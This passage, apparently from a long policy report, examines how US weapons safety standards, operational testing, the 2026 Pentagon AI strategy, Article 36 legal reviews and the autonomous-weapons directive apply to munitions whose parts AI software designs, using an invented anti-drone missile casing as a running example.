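| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
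| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A potential deadly accident has a risk rating of at least medium, however unlikely it is, unless engineers remove the hazard. Training and warning labels do not count as removing it.

The risk level determines who may sign: the programme manager for low and medium risks, the executive above the manager for serious risks, and the top acquisition official for high risks. For serious and high risks, the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), also requires formal agreement from a representative of the people who will be exposed to the risk. This representative must be about as senior as the official who signs, which makes the representative harder to overrule.

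### One casing, from hazard to signature

This example uses the two-soldier missile again, with invented numbers. A design agent told to save weight proposes a warhead casing with thin walls and internal ribs. An engineer notices that if a soldier drops the missile on concrete, a rib could crack, pinch the explosive and ignite it. That could kill the soldier, so the hazard's severity is catastrophic.

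Suppose one missile in 50 suffers such a drop during its life, and simulations predict that one drop in ten ignites the explosive. The probability that a given missile ignites this way is then $1/50 \times 1/10 = 1/500$, which counts as "occasional". The risk is high, so only the top acquisition official can accept it. If the Army bought 10,000 of these missiles, it should expect about 20 such accidents.

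The team therefore tries to reduce the risk. The standard ranks the ways of doing this, starting with a design that removes the hazard and ending with signs, training and protective equipment. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone when an accident could be catastrophic. The team thickens the ribs and puts a soft liner between the metal and the explosive. The simulations now predict one ignition in 1,000 drops, so the probability falls to 1 in 50,000, which is rated remote. The risk is therefore rated serious, and the executive above the programme manager can sign if the soldiers' representative agrees.

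Physical tests can support only some of these claims. If the team drops $n$ casings and none ignites, it can be 95 percent confident that the true ignition rate is below $r$, where $(1-r)^n = 0.05$. The risk is no longer rated high if the rate is below 1 in 20, which takes 59 drops without an ignition to show. A medium rating requires a rate below 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 such drops. Engineers can learn more per casing by dropping some from greater heights until they fail, but a medium rating would still depend heavily on simulation. For a casing that software picked from many candidates, the simulated result is probably too favourable, for the reasons discussed with Livermore's agents.

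The lower the estimated risk, the lower the rank of the person who has to accept it. An optimistic simulation would therefore understate the danger to soldiers and also move the decision from a senior executive to the programme manager, who has a schedule to keep. At medium risk, the soldiers' representative no longer has to agree. A programme could avoid this by rating an unfamiliar AI-proposed shape one level higher until engineers have tested it.

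The executive's signature covers one configuration of the missile. The programme records the hazard, the changes, the evidence and the acceptance in a tracking system. The government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the weapon and gets rights to studies, analyses and notes connected with those records. These could reasonably include the part of the agent's log about the ribs, although nobody writing these requirements in 2012 was thinking of such logs.

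### Software in the missile and software that designed it

MIL-STD-882E also has rules for software, based on how much control a program has over something dangerous. Engineers place each function in one of five categories. The highest is for autonomous software that could cause an accident before anyone can intervene, and the lowest is for software with no effect on safety. They combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to get an index, which determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the code. If the missile's seeker could steer it into a friendly aircraft before the operator could stop it, the seeker's software would fall under the strictest level, and engineers would analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.

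The design agent gets no index because the Department of Defense defines software as including commercial and reused programs "used in the system", and the agent stays on a contractor's server when the missile goes to the field.

The control categories make little sense for a program that finished running months before the launch. A lawyer could still argue that the definition of software covers a licensed AI model, because it lists "non-developmental items", which a separate entry describes as things a development programme uses without having developed them. A licensed model fits that description well, but the words "used in the system" still limit the definition.

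This gap is limited because the casing is hardware, and the standard covers hardware hazards whatever their origin. A crack gets the same rating whether an engineer or an AI agent made the rib too thin. However, nobody has to find out how the design software tends to fail, even though knowing this would help engineers decide where to look for hazards.

Other Pentagon rules come closer. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, includes a 2024 instruction on accrediting models and simulations, which means officially accepting one for a particular purpose. That should apply to the simulation that predicted the cracking, and arguably to a surrogate model used in its place. It is less suited to a language model that proposes shapes, because such a model doesn't simulate anything. DAU also lists a 2025 guidebook on testing "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", but it covers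 equipment that contains AI.

### How civil aviation qualifies its tools

Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because engineers use programs to write and check flight software. DO-330, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011, explains how to qualify such a tool, which means showing that people can rely on it for a stated job. A tool needs to be qualified if it replaces or reduces human work and nobody verifies its output.

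The amount of evidence required for a tool depends on how dangerous a failure of the flight software would be and on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that only checks code usually needs less evidence than one that writes flight code, because it can miss an existing error but can't put a new one into the aircraft. Of the five levels, the top one applies to a tool that writes code whose failure could crash an airliner, if nobody checks that code. Its developers must document and test it about as rigorously as the flight software itself.

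A munitions programme could apply this reasoning by either collecting evidence that the agent reliably produces sound casings within stated limits or verifying every casing without relying on the agent. The first option looks infeasible for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can fully specify what it should answer and test it against that specification. The second is feasible, and engineers already do much of it when they run independent simulations and break prototypes. However, it is expensive, especially if the agent produces a new casing every week.

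DO-330 covers tools for software and similar products, so it would not apply to a metal casing even in civil aviation. For the structure of large airliners, US federal rules allow a manufacturer to rely on analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the manufacturer must test. This rule most affects designs unlike anything engineers have built before, which are the ones generative software is best at producing.

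### What the explosives and fuze boards examine

A munition also goes before specialist safety boards. The Navy has a Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army a Fuze Safety Review Board. If two or more parts of the Department of Defense will use the weapon, their boards review it jointly. The department's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) applies joint review to ammunition and anything else that contains explosives. According to the *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide*, the boards mainly work from a package of safety data that the programme prepares. They can therefore question an AI-proposed casing closely, but they depend on the programme to tell them that AI proposed it.

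The boards check whether the fuze could set off the warhead too early. US fuze rules generally require at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical condition. The jolt of launch might release one and the flow of air in flight the other, so that a fall from a truck can't release both. Before the launch sequence starts, the chance that the fuze arms or fires must be no more than one in a million. As with the casing, repeated tests alone can't show this, so reviewers also examine whether the two features are really independent. An optimiser set to minimise weight might produce a design in which both features share a part, so that a single failure could defeat them both.

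A new explosive is tested in two stages, starting with small samples in a laboratory. Laboratory staff strike, rub and heat the samples, expose them to sparks and shocks, and check how they age and whether they react with materials the explosive will touch. If the results compare well with those of familiar explosives, the responsible authority qualifies the explosive for a role, such as the main charge of a warhead. Engineers then test it inside the complete munition. They drop the munition from 12 metres, shake it, heat it quickly and slowly, shoot at it, and set off another one beside it. In most of these tests, the munition should do nothing worse than burn.

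An AI-proposed casing filled with a long-established explosive would skip the first stage but not the second, because the casing affects how the explosive behaves. In a fire, a strong, tightly sealed casing traps gas, and the rising pressure can turn burning into an explosion. Software that optimises only for strength may therefore make a fire more dangerous. This fits the Department of Defense's warning, in its 2012 text, that a fix designed for one discipline can create hazards in another.

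Public demonstrations provide little evidence on these questions. Hurwitz (2026), in Mother Jones, describes a drone warhead called BRAKER, which the Army 3D-printed and used to blow up a makeshift bunker at an Alabama test site in March 2026. She reports no role for AI in its design. The test showed that the warhead explodes as intended, but a safety board mostly wants to know whether it might explode unintentionally.

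### Half the staff at the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own purchases. The services' test agencies carry out most operational tests, but the director approves the test plans for weapons on the oversight list, analyses the results, and reports on major weapons to the defence secretary and Congress before full production. The director could, for instance, refuse a plan that tests a missile only in mild weather.

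In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The 48 lost salaries are a small fraction of that, so most of the saving must come from cutting outside support, including the analysts who did much of the office's statistical work.

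A testing office outside the services is useful because it has no stake in the programme. The argument for a smaller office is that the services already have testers, and a second layer can delay a programme without finding anything new. AI-assisted design adds to the office's work, because someone has to ask how the software's search was run as well as whether the tested version is the one the factory will build. The law required the director to have "sufficient professional staff" but set no number, so Hegseth could halve the office without asking Congress.

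### What the January 2026 AI strategy would let the Pentagon waive

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which Hegseth signed in January 2026, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

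The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, which protects some checks much better than others. Congress wrote operational testing of major programmes into law, and the engineering instruction cites a statute for its rules on munitions that resist accidental explosion. But the risk matrix, the rank of the official who signs and the joint safety reviews come mainly from the department's own standards and instructions, so the board could in principle waive them. The strategy does not name any safety standard as a blocker. It aims to speed up AI, and it is unclear whether an ordinary metal casing would count as an AI capability because AI had designed it.

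A waiver is often unnecessary because risk acceptance already allows an official to move fast. In an emergency, the top acquisition official can accept a high risk in an afternoon if the troops' representative agrees. That leaves a record of the hazard, the evidence and the person who decided. If the board waives the assessment instead, the soldiers face the same hazard, but there may be no such record, and without one an investigator would find it harder to establish who knew about the hazard.

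One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Open Arsenal, is directly about creating weapons. It starts from technical intelligence about enemy equipment and aims to turn "intel into weapons in hours not years". The description doesn't specify whether AI would do the designing. Hours might be enough to change a jammer's software in response to a new enemy radio, but dropping and inspecting 59 casings would take longer.

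Another requirement in the strategy could make designs harder to trace. The Department of War wants its people to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A missile takes years to develop, so the model that proposed its casing could easily be replaced a dozen times during the casing's life. If a rib cracks in the field, investigators may want to rerun the design with the original model, which they can do only if someone has kept it.

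### Project Agincourt and combat as a test

In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to create it.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders are Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. They planned to consult Congress by the end of 2026 about giving the command its own powers to buy equipment. According to their memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

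In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". According to the trade site MeriTalk, the letter does not specify when operational testing will begin. West and Strasiser also promised that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Operational testers share this aim and differ from Agincourt's leaders mainly on timing, since traditional operational testing happens before large-scale production, while combat tests a weapon only after at least some troops have it.

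Neither document discusses the use of AI to design weapons. The drones will often contain AI, and some may need separate approval for their autonomy. But a command that rewards quick adaptation will attract companies whose software can redesign an airframe overnight, and the safety rules will then have to cover designs that change every week.

### Testing when designs change every week

Supporters of speed point out that soldiers also die while they wait for better equipment. Marines in Iraq asked in February 2005 for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not place large orders until 2007. This case supports fast decisions more than light testing, because the main delay came from disagreement about what to buy, and the Pentagon still ran blast tests while it rushed the vehicles into service.

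The choice between waiting and fielding can be written down simply. Suppose a new version would save $L$ more lives a week than what the troops have now, and testing would delay it by $T$ weeks. There is a probability $p$ that it has a dangerous defect, which would kill $H$ people before anyone withdrew it, and testing would catch a share $c$ of such defects. Testing first saves lives on balance if

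$$p\,c\,H > L\,T$$

For the first missile, when soldiers have no defence against drones, $L$ might be 2. A ten-week test then costs 20 lives. If $p$ is 0.2, $c$ is 0.8 and $H$ is 40, the test saves only 6.4, and the Army should field the missile at once. The next week, the design agent proposes a slightly better fin. The soldiers already have a working missile, so $L$ may be only 0.05, and a four-week test costs 0.2 lives. Even if the chance of a defect is just 2 percent, the test saves 0.64. (These numbers are invented too, and different ones could reverse either answer.)

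Weekly changes therefore weaken the case for skipping tests, as long as the previous version still works. But if the enemy adapts, for example with new jamming that makes last month's drone useless, $L$ jumps back up and waiting becomes harmful again. This happens often in drone warfare, so a sensible rule would treat a response to new jamming differently from a routine improvement.

Testing also needn't make new versions less frequent. If each test takes four weeks and a new design arrives every week, four versions are in testing at any time and one still comes out every week. The programme needs enough ranges, equipment and testers to handle four at once, but the 2025 cuts reduced testing capacity at the Pentagon level.

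Critics of relying on combat evidence object that it arrives only after the weapon is fielded. If the design changes weekly and reports from the front take three weeks, the evidence also describes a version three designs out of date. Small production runs limit the evidence further. If a version has a run of 200 drones and none explodes in a soldier's hands, the Army can be 95 percent confident only that the accident rate is below about 1.5 percent, while the standard classes a deadly accident as high risk at 0.1 percent. Combat can show fairly quickly that one drone hits its target more often than another, because hits are common, but it is a poor way to find out whether the casing is safe.

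Combat evidence can also be hard to interpret. American submarines began the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had barely tested with live warheads. It ran too deep, and its exploders often failed. Captains complained early on, but the officials responsible for the torpedo tended to blame the crews, and each fault hid another. Inexpensive tests later revealed the causes. In June 1942, officers fired torpedoes through a fishing net and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The following summer, after more than a year of failures in combat, others dropped torpedoes from a crane and traced another fault to the part meant to set off the warhead on impact.

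A commander could still get new drones every week if engineers froze the designs of the fuze, the explosive and the casing, whose failures are rare and deadly, and let the airframe, antenna and navigation software change freely. The AI strategy's demand for modular equipment would help. For parts that have to change, a safety board could approve a range of designs instead of a single one. For example, it could approve every casing with walls between 6 and 10 millimetres after testing the thinnest, the thickest and some in between.

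Both measures would cut the number of signatures. AcqNotes' *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Process*, a guide for procurement staff, notes that a joint weapon needs a new review when a change may affect its safety. Weekly changes could mean 52 reviews a year, and a reviewer who sees a nearly identical package every week may stop reading it closely. Someone still has to decide which changes may affect safety, which isn't always obvious. For example, a lighter airframe might vibrate more and shake loose a fuze that nobody has changed.

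## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

A safety board checks whether a munition might injure the soldiers who carry it, while the lawyers who review it consider the enemy soldiers it hits and the civilians nearby. Both have to decide when a changed design needs a new review, and software that produces dozens of versions makes that decision harder.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the duty to review new weapons in one sentence and does not explain how to do it. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), a handbook published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), collects the legal tests and the few national procedures that governments had disclosed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines how the duty applies to AI in weapons and in targeting. Applying the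 duty to designs that AI proposes takes some extra reasoning.

### What the sentence requires

The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. Buchan reads "study" to include research that a state pays a company or university to do. Lawyers can do a light review at that stage and a closer one once development begins. A state that buys a finished missile must also review it and can't rely on the seller's or another government's opinion.

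Article 36 binds only states, so it does not at first cover weapons that a company designs with its own money. Buchan interprets the state as starting to "study" such a weapon when officials examine it for some legal purpose, such as an export licence. A company could therefore run a design generator for a year and discard 10,000 designs before any government lawyer had to look at one.

States must review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, McClelland (2003) defined a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan thinks this covers Lavender, the Israeli software that marks people as possible bombing targets, even though humans make the final decision. Design software affects an attack much less directly, and no soldier uses it in combat. Lawyers would probably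 have to review the warhead it proposed but not the software itself, a gap similar to the one in the safety standard.

The reviewer must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer considers only the weapon's "normal or expected use", because almost any weapon can be misused. Poison is unlawful in all circumstances, while a warhead with a very wide blast may be lawful against tanks in a desert but unlawful against the same tanks in a crowded town. In the second case, the reviewer can ask for a different design or approve the weapon with conditions, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement.

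More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, although both review their weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, also imposes the duty on states outside the protocol. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats Article 36 as the written form of an older duty to apply the law in good faith. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, also argue that the duty to review weapons binds all states. The US government rejects this view and says it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

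Buchan sees problems with the claim that Article 36 is customary law, partly because so few parties to the protocol seem to comply with it. But he argues that the general duty to respect the law of war requires every state to check a weapon before fielding it. Under that narrower duty, a state outside the protocol could wait to review a design until it was finished, when changes cost the most.

### The tests a weapon has to pass

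Reviewers begin with weapons that a treaty or customary law specifically bans, such as chemical and biological weapons and lasers designed to blind. Another rule bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays can't detect. An optimiser told to save weight could raise a problem under this rule by replacing a metal casing with plastic. The plastic casing would not break the rule if blast or metal fragments did most of the harm, but somebody would have to notice the material and check how the weapon injures. The list of bans also grows. States agreed to a treaty against cluster munitions in 2008, two years after the ICRC's handbook, and a state that joins a new treaty has to review the weapons it already owns.

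If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to rules that cover all weapons. One of these, the rule against unnecessary suffering, protects enemy soldiers. According to Lawand and colleagues, states generally agree that a weapon breaks this rule if it causes suffering with no military purpose, but they disagree about how to measure this. Many states weigh the injury against the military advantage, and some also consider whether a less harmful alternative was available.

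The protocol prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause" superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. US reviewers consider whether the weapon's intended use is "calculated to cause superfluous injury". The two tests might give different answers if an optimiser found a fragment shape that causes unusually severe wounds nobody planned. The protocol clearly covers such a shape. The US wording is less clear, but officials who know about the wounds and still approve the design can hardly claim that the wounds were unplanned.

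Indiscriminate weapons are ones that soldiers can't aim at a specific military target, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. Reviewers look at accuracy, the area covered, and how often the munition fails to explode and remains a danger to civilians. The protocol also bans weapons that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, so reviewers ask how long the damage would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The environmental question is usually easy to answer for a missile that two soldiers can carry.

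For weapons that no existing rule covers, Lawand and colleagues add a final test based on "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan and the US government regard those phrases as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate ban.

### Sweden, Australia and the United States

Countries organise these reviews differently. Lawand and colleagues described the Swedish and Australian systems as they stood in 2006. Sweden's review body still covers studies, development, new purchases and modifications, according to the Government of Sweden's *Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects*. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) explained its practice in answers to a research institute in Stockholm.

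| | Sweden | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A delegation appointed by the government, including weapons researchers, military medical staff and a Foreign Ministry lawyer | The head of the defence force's legal service, who consults experts from other defence agencies | Lawyers of the service that wants the weapon |
| When | From the study stage onward; the delegation can also open a case itself | As large projects move through approval, and when troops propose changes in the field | Before the service acquires the weapon |
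| If there is a problem | The delegation urges design changes, a different project or limits on use; the government hears appeals | The reviewer can approve the weapon with limits on its use | The lawyer gives an opinion; policy forbids buying an unlawful weapon |
| Records | Subject to press freedom law, with exceptions for security | A central register, subject to freedom of information law | Kept on file, generally not public |

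Sweden's delegation looks best suited to reviewing an AI-proposed design because it includes people who can question a simulation. American lawyers depend mostly on what the developer sends, although they can ask for more. They also can't impose conditions on a weapon's use on their own, and can only advise the service to change its training or rules of engagement.

The word "urge" suggests that the Swedish delegation has no formal veto. Lawand and colleagues argue that it should not need one, because a state that finds a weapon unlawful is legally obliged to halt the project.

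Accounts conflict on how open the United States is about its weapons reviews. A 2001 presentation cited by Lawand and colleagues described most of them as unclassified and available on request, but in its 2017 answers the Pentagon treats them as confidential legal advice. The rules have also changed since then, and the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), a newer edition of a 1979 regulation, now includes cyber weapons.

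Whether a design needs review also depends on how a country defines a weapon. In 2017 the US Navy and Air Force did not count launch platforms such as ships and aircraft as weapons. If AI designed a drone's airframe, American lawyers might therefore review only the missile it carries. Denmark's military manual also requires a review of delivery systems. A drone that crashes into its target and explodes is itself a munition, so it would presumably need a review in both countries.

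### The dispute over expanding bullets

Public examples of a review that blocked a weapon are hard to find, because governments keep most of the files closed and designers may drop an unlawful idea before it reaches a lawyer. Disagreements between governments and outside experts are easier to document.

An expanding bullet flattens or opens inside the body and makes a wider wound. An 1899 declaration bans these bullets in war, and the ICRC lists the ban as customary law. The United States never joined the declaration. In 2013 the Pentagon reviewed the question with the State Department and confirmed its view that the ban is not customary law. On this view, expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

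The Pentagon argues, among other things, that police forces' wide use of expanding bullets suggests states do not consider them inherently inhumane. This argument has some merit. Police use them partly because a bullet that stops in one person's body is less likely to hit a bystander. But police usually fire pistols, and a rifle bullet carries several times as much energy, so their experience is weak evidence of the wounds an expanding rifle bullet would cause.

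Software set to maximise a bullet's stopping power might well propose a tip that opens on impact. A reviewer who accepted the ICRC's list would reject the design immediately, while an American reviewer would first consider the suffering it would cause. A company that sold to both the United States and a country that accepted the list would need to set different limits for each customer before running the software.

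A favourable opinion also does not bind the enemy. During the First World War, US Army lawyers found a new armour-piercing bullet lawful, but American pilots hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if they were captured with it.

### Forty versions of one warhead

Suppose the Army decides to use the two-soldier missile against infantry as well as drones. That change alone calls for another review, even if the hardware stays the same, because lawyers assess a weapon together with its expected use. A generator then proposes forty versions of the warhead. In 31 of them, only the internal ribs and mounting points differ. Six break into fragments that are dangerous out to 25 metres instead of 15. The other three have plastic casings. (These figures are invented.)

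Whether each version of a weapon counts as "new" depends on the country. Buchan thinks only a material change triggers another review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one, but modifying software that defends a state's networks so that it can also attack an enemy's would. Britain's published policy calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

American rules set two different thresholds. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, cites a Pentagon directive that requires a review of every new or modified weapon. Under the Army's own policy, an earlier opinion lapses when soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. (The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has its own rule on modified systems.)

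One review could reasonably cover the 31 versions with different ribs, provided engineers show that the ribs don't affect how the casing breaks up. The ribs could easily do so, since the pattern of thick and thin metal helps determine the size of the fragments.

The six wider-reaching versions need a separate assessment. Increasing the radius from 15 to 25 metres increases the dangerous area from about 700 to nearly 2,000 square metres. In a street with one person for every 50 square metres, 39 people would be in that area instead of 14. A reviewer might approve these versions only for use away from towns. The reviewer would have to find out whether most of the injuries from the three plastic versions would come from fragments that don't show up on X-rays.

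At the study stage, the lawyer can give the whole family one light review instead of writing forty separate opinions. In this review, the lawyer checks the limits that engineers have set for the generator, such as the permitted materials, the maximum dangerous radius and the range of fragment sizes. The version that the Army chooses then gets a full review. The two Army lawyers suggest something similar for modifications in the field, with one overarching review of a base system and quicker reviews of changes at a lower level.

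A series of small changes can defeat any of these rules. If each new version increases the dangerous radius by 4 percent, nobody is likely to call a single change material. After 13 versions, though, the radius has grown from 15 metres to

$$15 \times 1.04^{13} \approx 25 \text{ metres}$$

With weekly updates, this would take three months. Lawyers can catch the drift by comparing each version with the last one they reviewed in full, rather than with the previous week's.

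### What a simulation can show about wounds

To judge the suffering a weapon would cause, reviewers need to know how large the wounds will be, how many victims are likely to die, and whether the design causes injuries that ordinary weapons don't. If a weapon injures people in an unfamiliar way, Lawand and colleagues also ask whether medical staff would recognise the injuries and could treat them in a reasonably equipped hospital.

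A simulation of the warhead can predict the number of fragments and each one's mass, speed and direction. These predictions are useful evidence about the area at risk, but they do not directly describe wounds. A half-gram fragment moving at 1,000 metres per second and a 2-gram fragment moving at 500 metres per second both have 250 joules of energy, but they could cause very different wounds. Predicting wounds takes a second model, which researchers have to check against medical records and test shots into gelatine blocks that imitate flesh. The death rate also depends on body armour, infection and the distance to a surgeon.

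A model that predicts wounds may be fairly reliable for ordinary steel fragments because doctors have seen many similar wounds. An AI design generator may propose long twisted fragments that doctors have never seen, and the model would have to extrapolate. The Navy asks developers to compare a new weapon's accuracy with that of weapons its lawyers have already reviewed. A similar comparison of wounds would help with the ordinary fragments but not with the twisted ones.

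As with Livermore's agents, the versions that pass a 15-metre limit in simulation will tend to include some whose dangerous radius the simulation underestimates. Engineers should therefore also fire a few of them, including the most extreme. American reviewers can ask for such tests. In 2017 the Air Force listed computer modelling among the evidence its lawyers considered, alongside tests and laboratory studies. The Army's 1979 regulation required developers to run wound experiments if Army lawyers asked for them. A lawyer who didn't know that the wound data came from a surrogate model would have less reason to ask for experiments.

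Software could also make the test for unnecessary suffering stricter. When engineers develop only one warhead, a reviewer can rarely tell whether a less harmful one would have worked. If the software produces forty versions, the results may show whether one would. If version 17 stops soldiers as reliably as version 4 but causes fewer lasting injuries, a state that considers alternatives would have a good reason to reject version 4. The reviewer can make this comparison only if the engineers kept the rejected versions and recorded their predicted wounds as well as their weight and cost.

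### Few known reviews and little outside checking

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist that Buchan quotes. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons* also reports that only a few are known to have formal procedures. Some other governments may review weapons without announcing it, since Article 36 does not require a standing committee and a single qualified official can carry out a review. But an informal check by one official is not very reassuring when the design is unfamiliar and depends on simulation.

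This matters most for countries that buy their weapons abroad. The buyer needs the seller's data for its own review, but McClelland warned that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about accuracy, effects or even legality. A buyer of an AI-designed warhead should therefore ask for test results from the version it will receive, as well as the predictions that led the seller to choose it.

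Each state also judges its own weapons. States party to the protocol must describe their review procedures to one another if asked, but they do not have to share their findings. France has proposed that states exchange information on these procedures and agree on best practices. That would make it easier to see which states conduct reviews, but a state could follow an excellent procedure and still reach the conclusion it wanted. Including reviewers from outside the defence ministry, as Sweden does, is a modest protection against this.

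A government could keep its reviews secret and still publish how many it carried out each year and how many led to a design change. This would help answer critics who doubt that reviews ever change anything.

The ICRC recommends reviewing a weapon as early as possible, but Roberson and colleagues found that reviews in Australia usually happened late. Design software makes a late review a bigger problem, because even a month after the search finishes, the team may already have cut thousands of candidates to one and started building it.

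Reviews also examine the weapon more closely than its later use. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender could in principle pass an Article 36 review and still contribute to unlawful attacks, because it produces targets faster than people can properly check them. They also cite Project Maven, an American system that began as a video analysis tool and was later used for targeting.

The Pentagon would reply that other lawyers advise commanders on operations. This division of labour works fairly well for a metal casing, which behaves the same way in every army, but less well for software whose purpose can change. Buchan wants reviewers to write down their findings for the commanders who will use the weapon. In his example, a robot vehicle armed with a machine gun distinguishes civilians from combatants well in tests at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground.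 Commanders would then get a checklist of the conditions in which they can use the vehicle.

### Bringing lawyers in at the design stage

Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment is no longer enough, because systems that use machine learning can change afterwards. They propose considering the law throughout a system's life. Planners would identify the legal obligations, designers would make the system explainable and open to audit, developers would test it against the law, and operators would learn what they are accountable for. Under its 2024 guide, Australia similarly plans to review autonomous weapons from inception through their time in service. Buchan disagrees with continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change.

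That dispute concerns AI inside weapons. A steel casing designed by AI does not change after it leaves the factory, so continuous review would add little unless the factory kept changing the design. The case for early review is stronger, because the choice of scoring rule can settle legal questions before any person sees the results. If the rule rewards only low weight and a wide spread of fragments, danger to bystanders counts for nothing in the search. A lawyer who reads the rule before the search starts can object while it is still easy to change.

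Lawyers who help set the limits may be reluctant to find fault with the result, so a different lawyer should do the final review. There may also be too few lawyers. The two Army lawyers who wrote for the Lieber Institute call the Army's central review office "a single point of failure" that can't keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, giving regional commands authority over some categories of weapon, and using AI to help prioritize cases for the central office.

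Field lawyers would be faster, but Buchan doubts that they could always reach the technical experts they need. They also work closely with the commanders who want the weapon. Using AI to sort the cases is reasonable if the rules are simple. An ordinary program can flag every plastic casing and every radius above 15 metres. If a language model sorts the cases and a copy of it proposed the warhead, the sorting model might overlook the plastic for the same reason that the copy chose it.

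## The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

Lawyers and safety boards within the armed services can clear most weapons. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the Pentagon's top officials, before full development and again before troops receive them. This senior review is the closest thing the United States has to a standing approval committee for weapons that contain AI, though many such weapons do not go through it.

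The rules for this review are in DoD Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the original version in November 2012. The Department of Defense replaced it in 2023 with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and requires a review every year because AI is changing quickly. No update seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, and the details below follow it.

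### Which weapons need the review

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but all tanks of a certain model are not.

The missile whose seeker chooses one drone from a swarm could therefore be either semi-autonomous or autonomous. It is probably still semi-autonomous if a soldier picks out the swarm and the seeker only decides which drone in it to hit, but it is autonomous if it can attack any small drone it comes across.

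Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Neither do these autonomous ones:

- Weapons that defend an occupied base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may target only equipment, and an operator must be able to step in and stop them.
- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions.
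- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These exemptions depend on how troops use a weapon as well as on what it can do. An autonomous version of the anti-drone missile could be exempt if a crew fired it from a truck to protect the truck. The same missile would seem to need the review if two soldiers on foot carried it to protect themselves, because they are neither a base nor a vehicle. Commanders may not move a weapon from an exempt use to another use without approval.

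Cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether.

Programmes are supposed to document any finding that their weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing, AI and other offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. If a programme wrongly concludes that its drone is semi-autonomous, the directive doesn't ensure that the group will hear about it.

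### Who approves and what they must find

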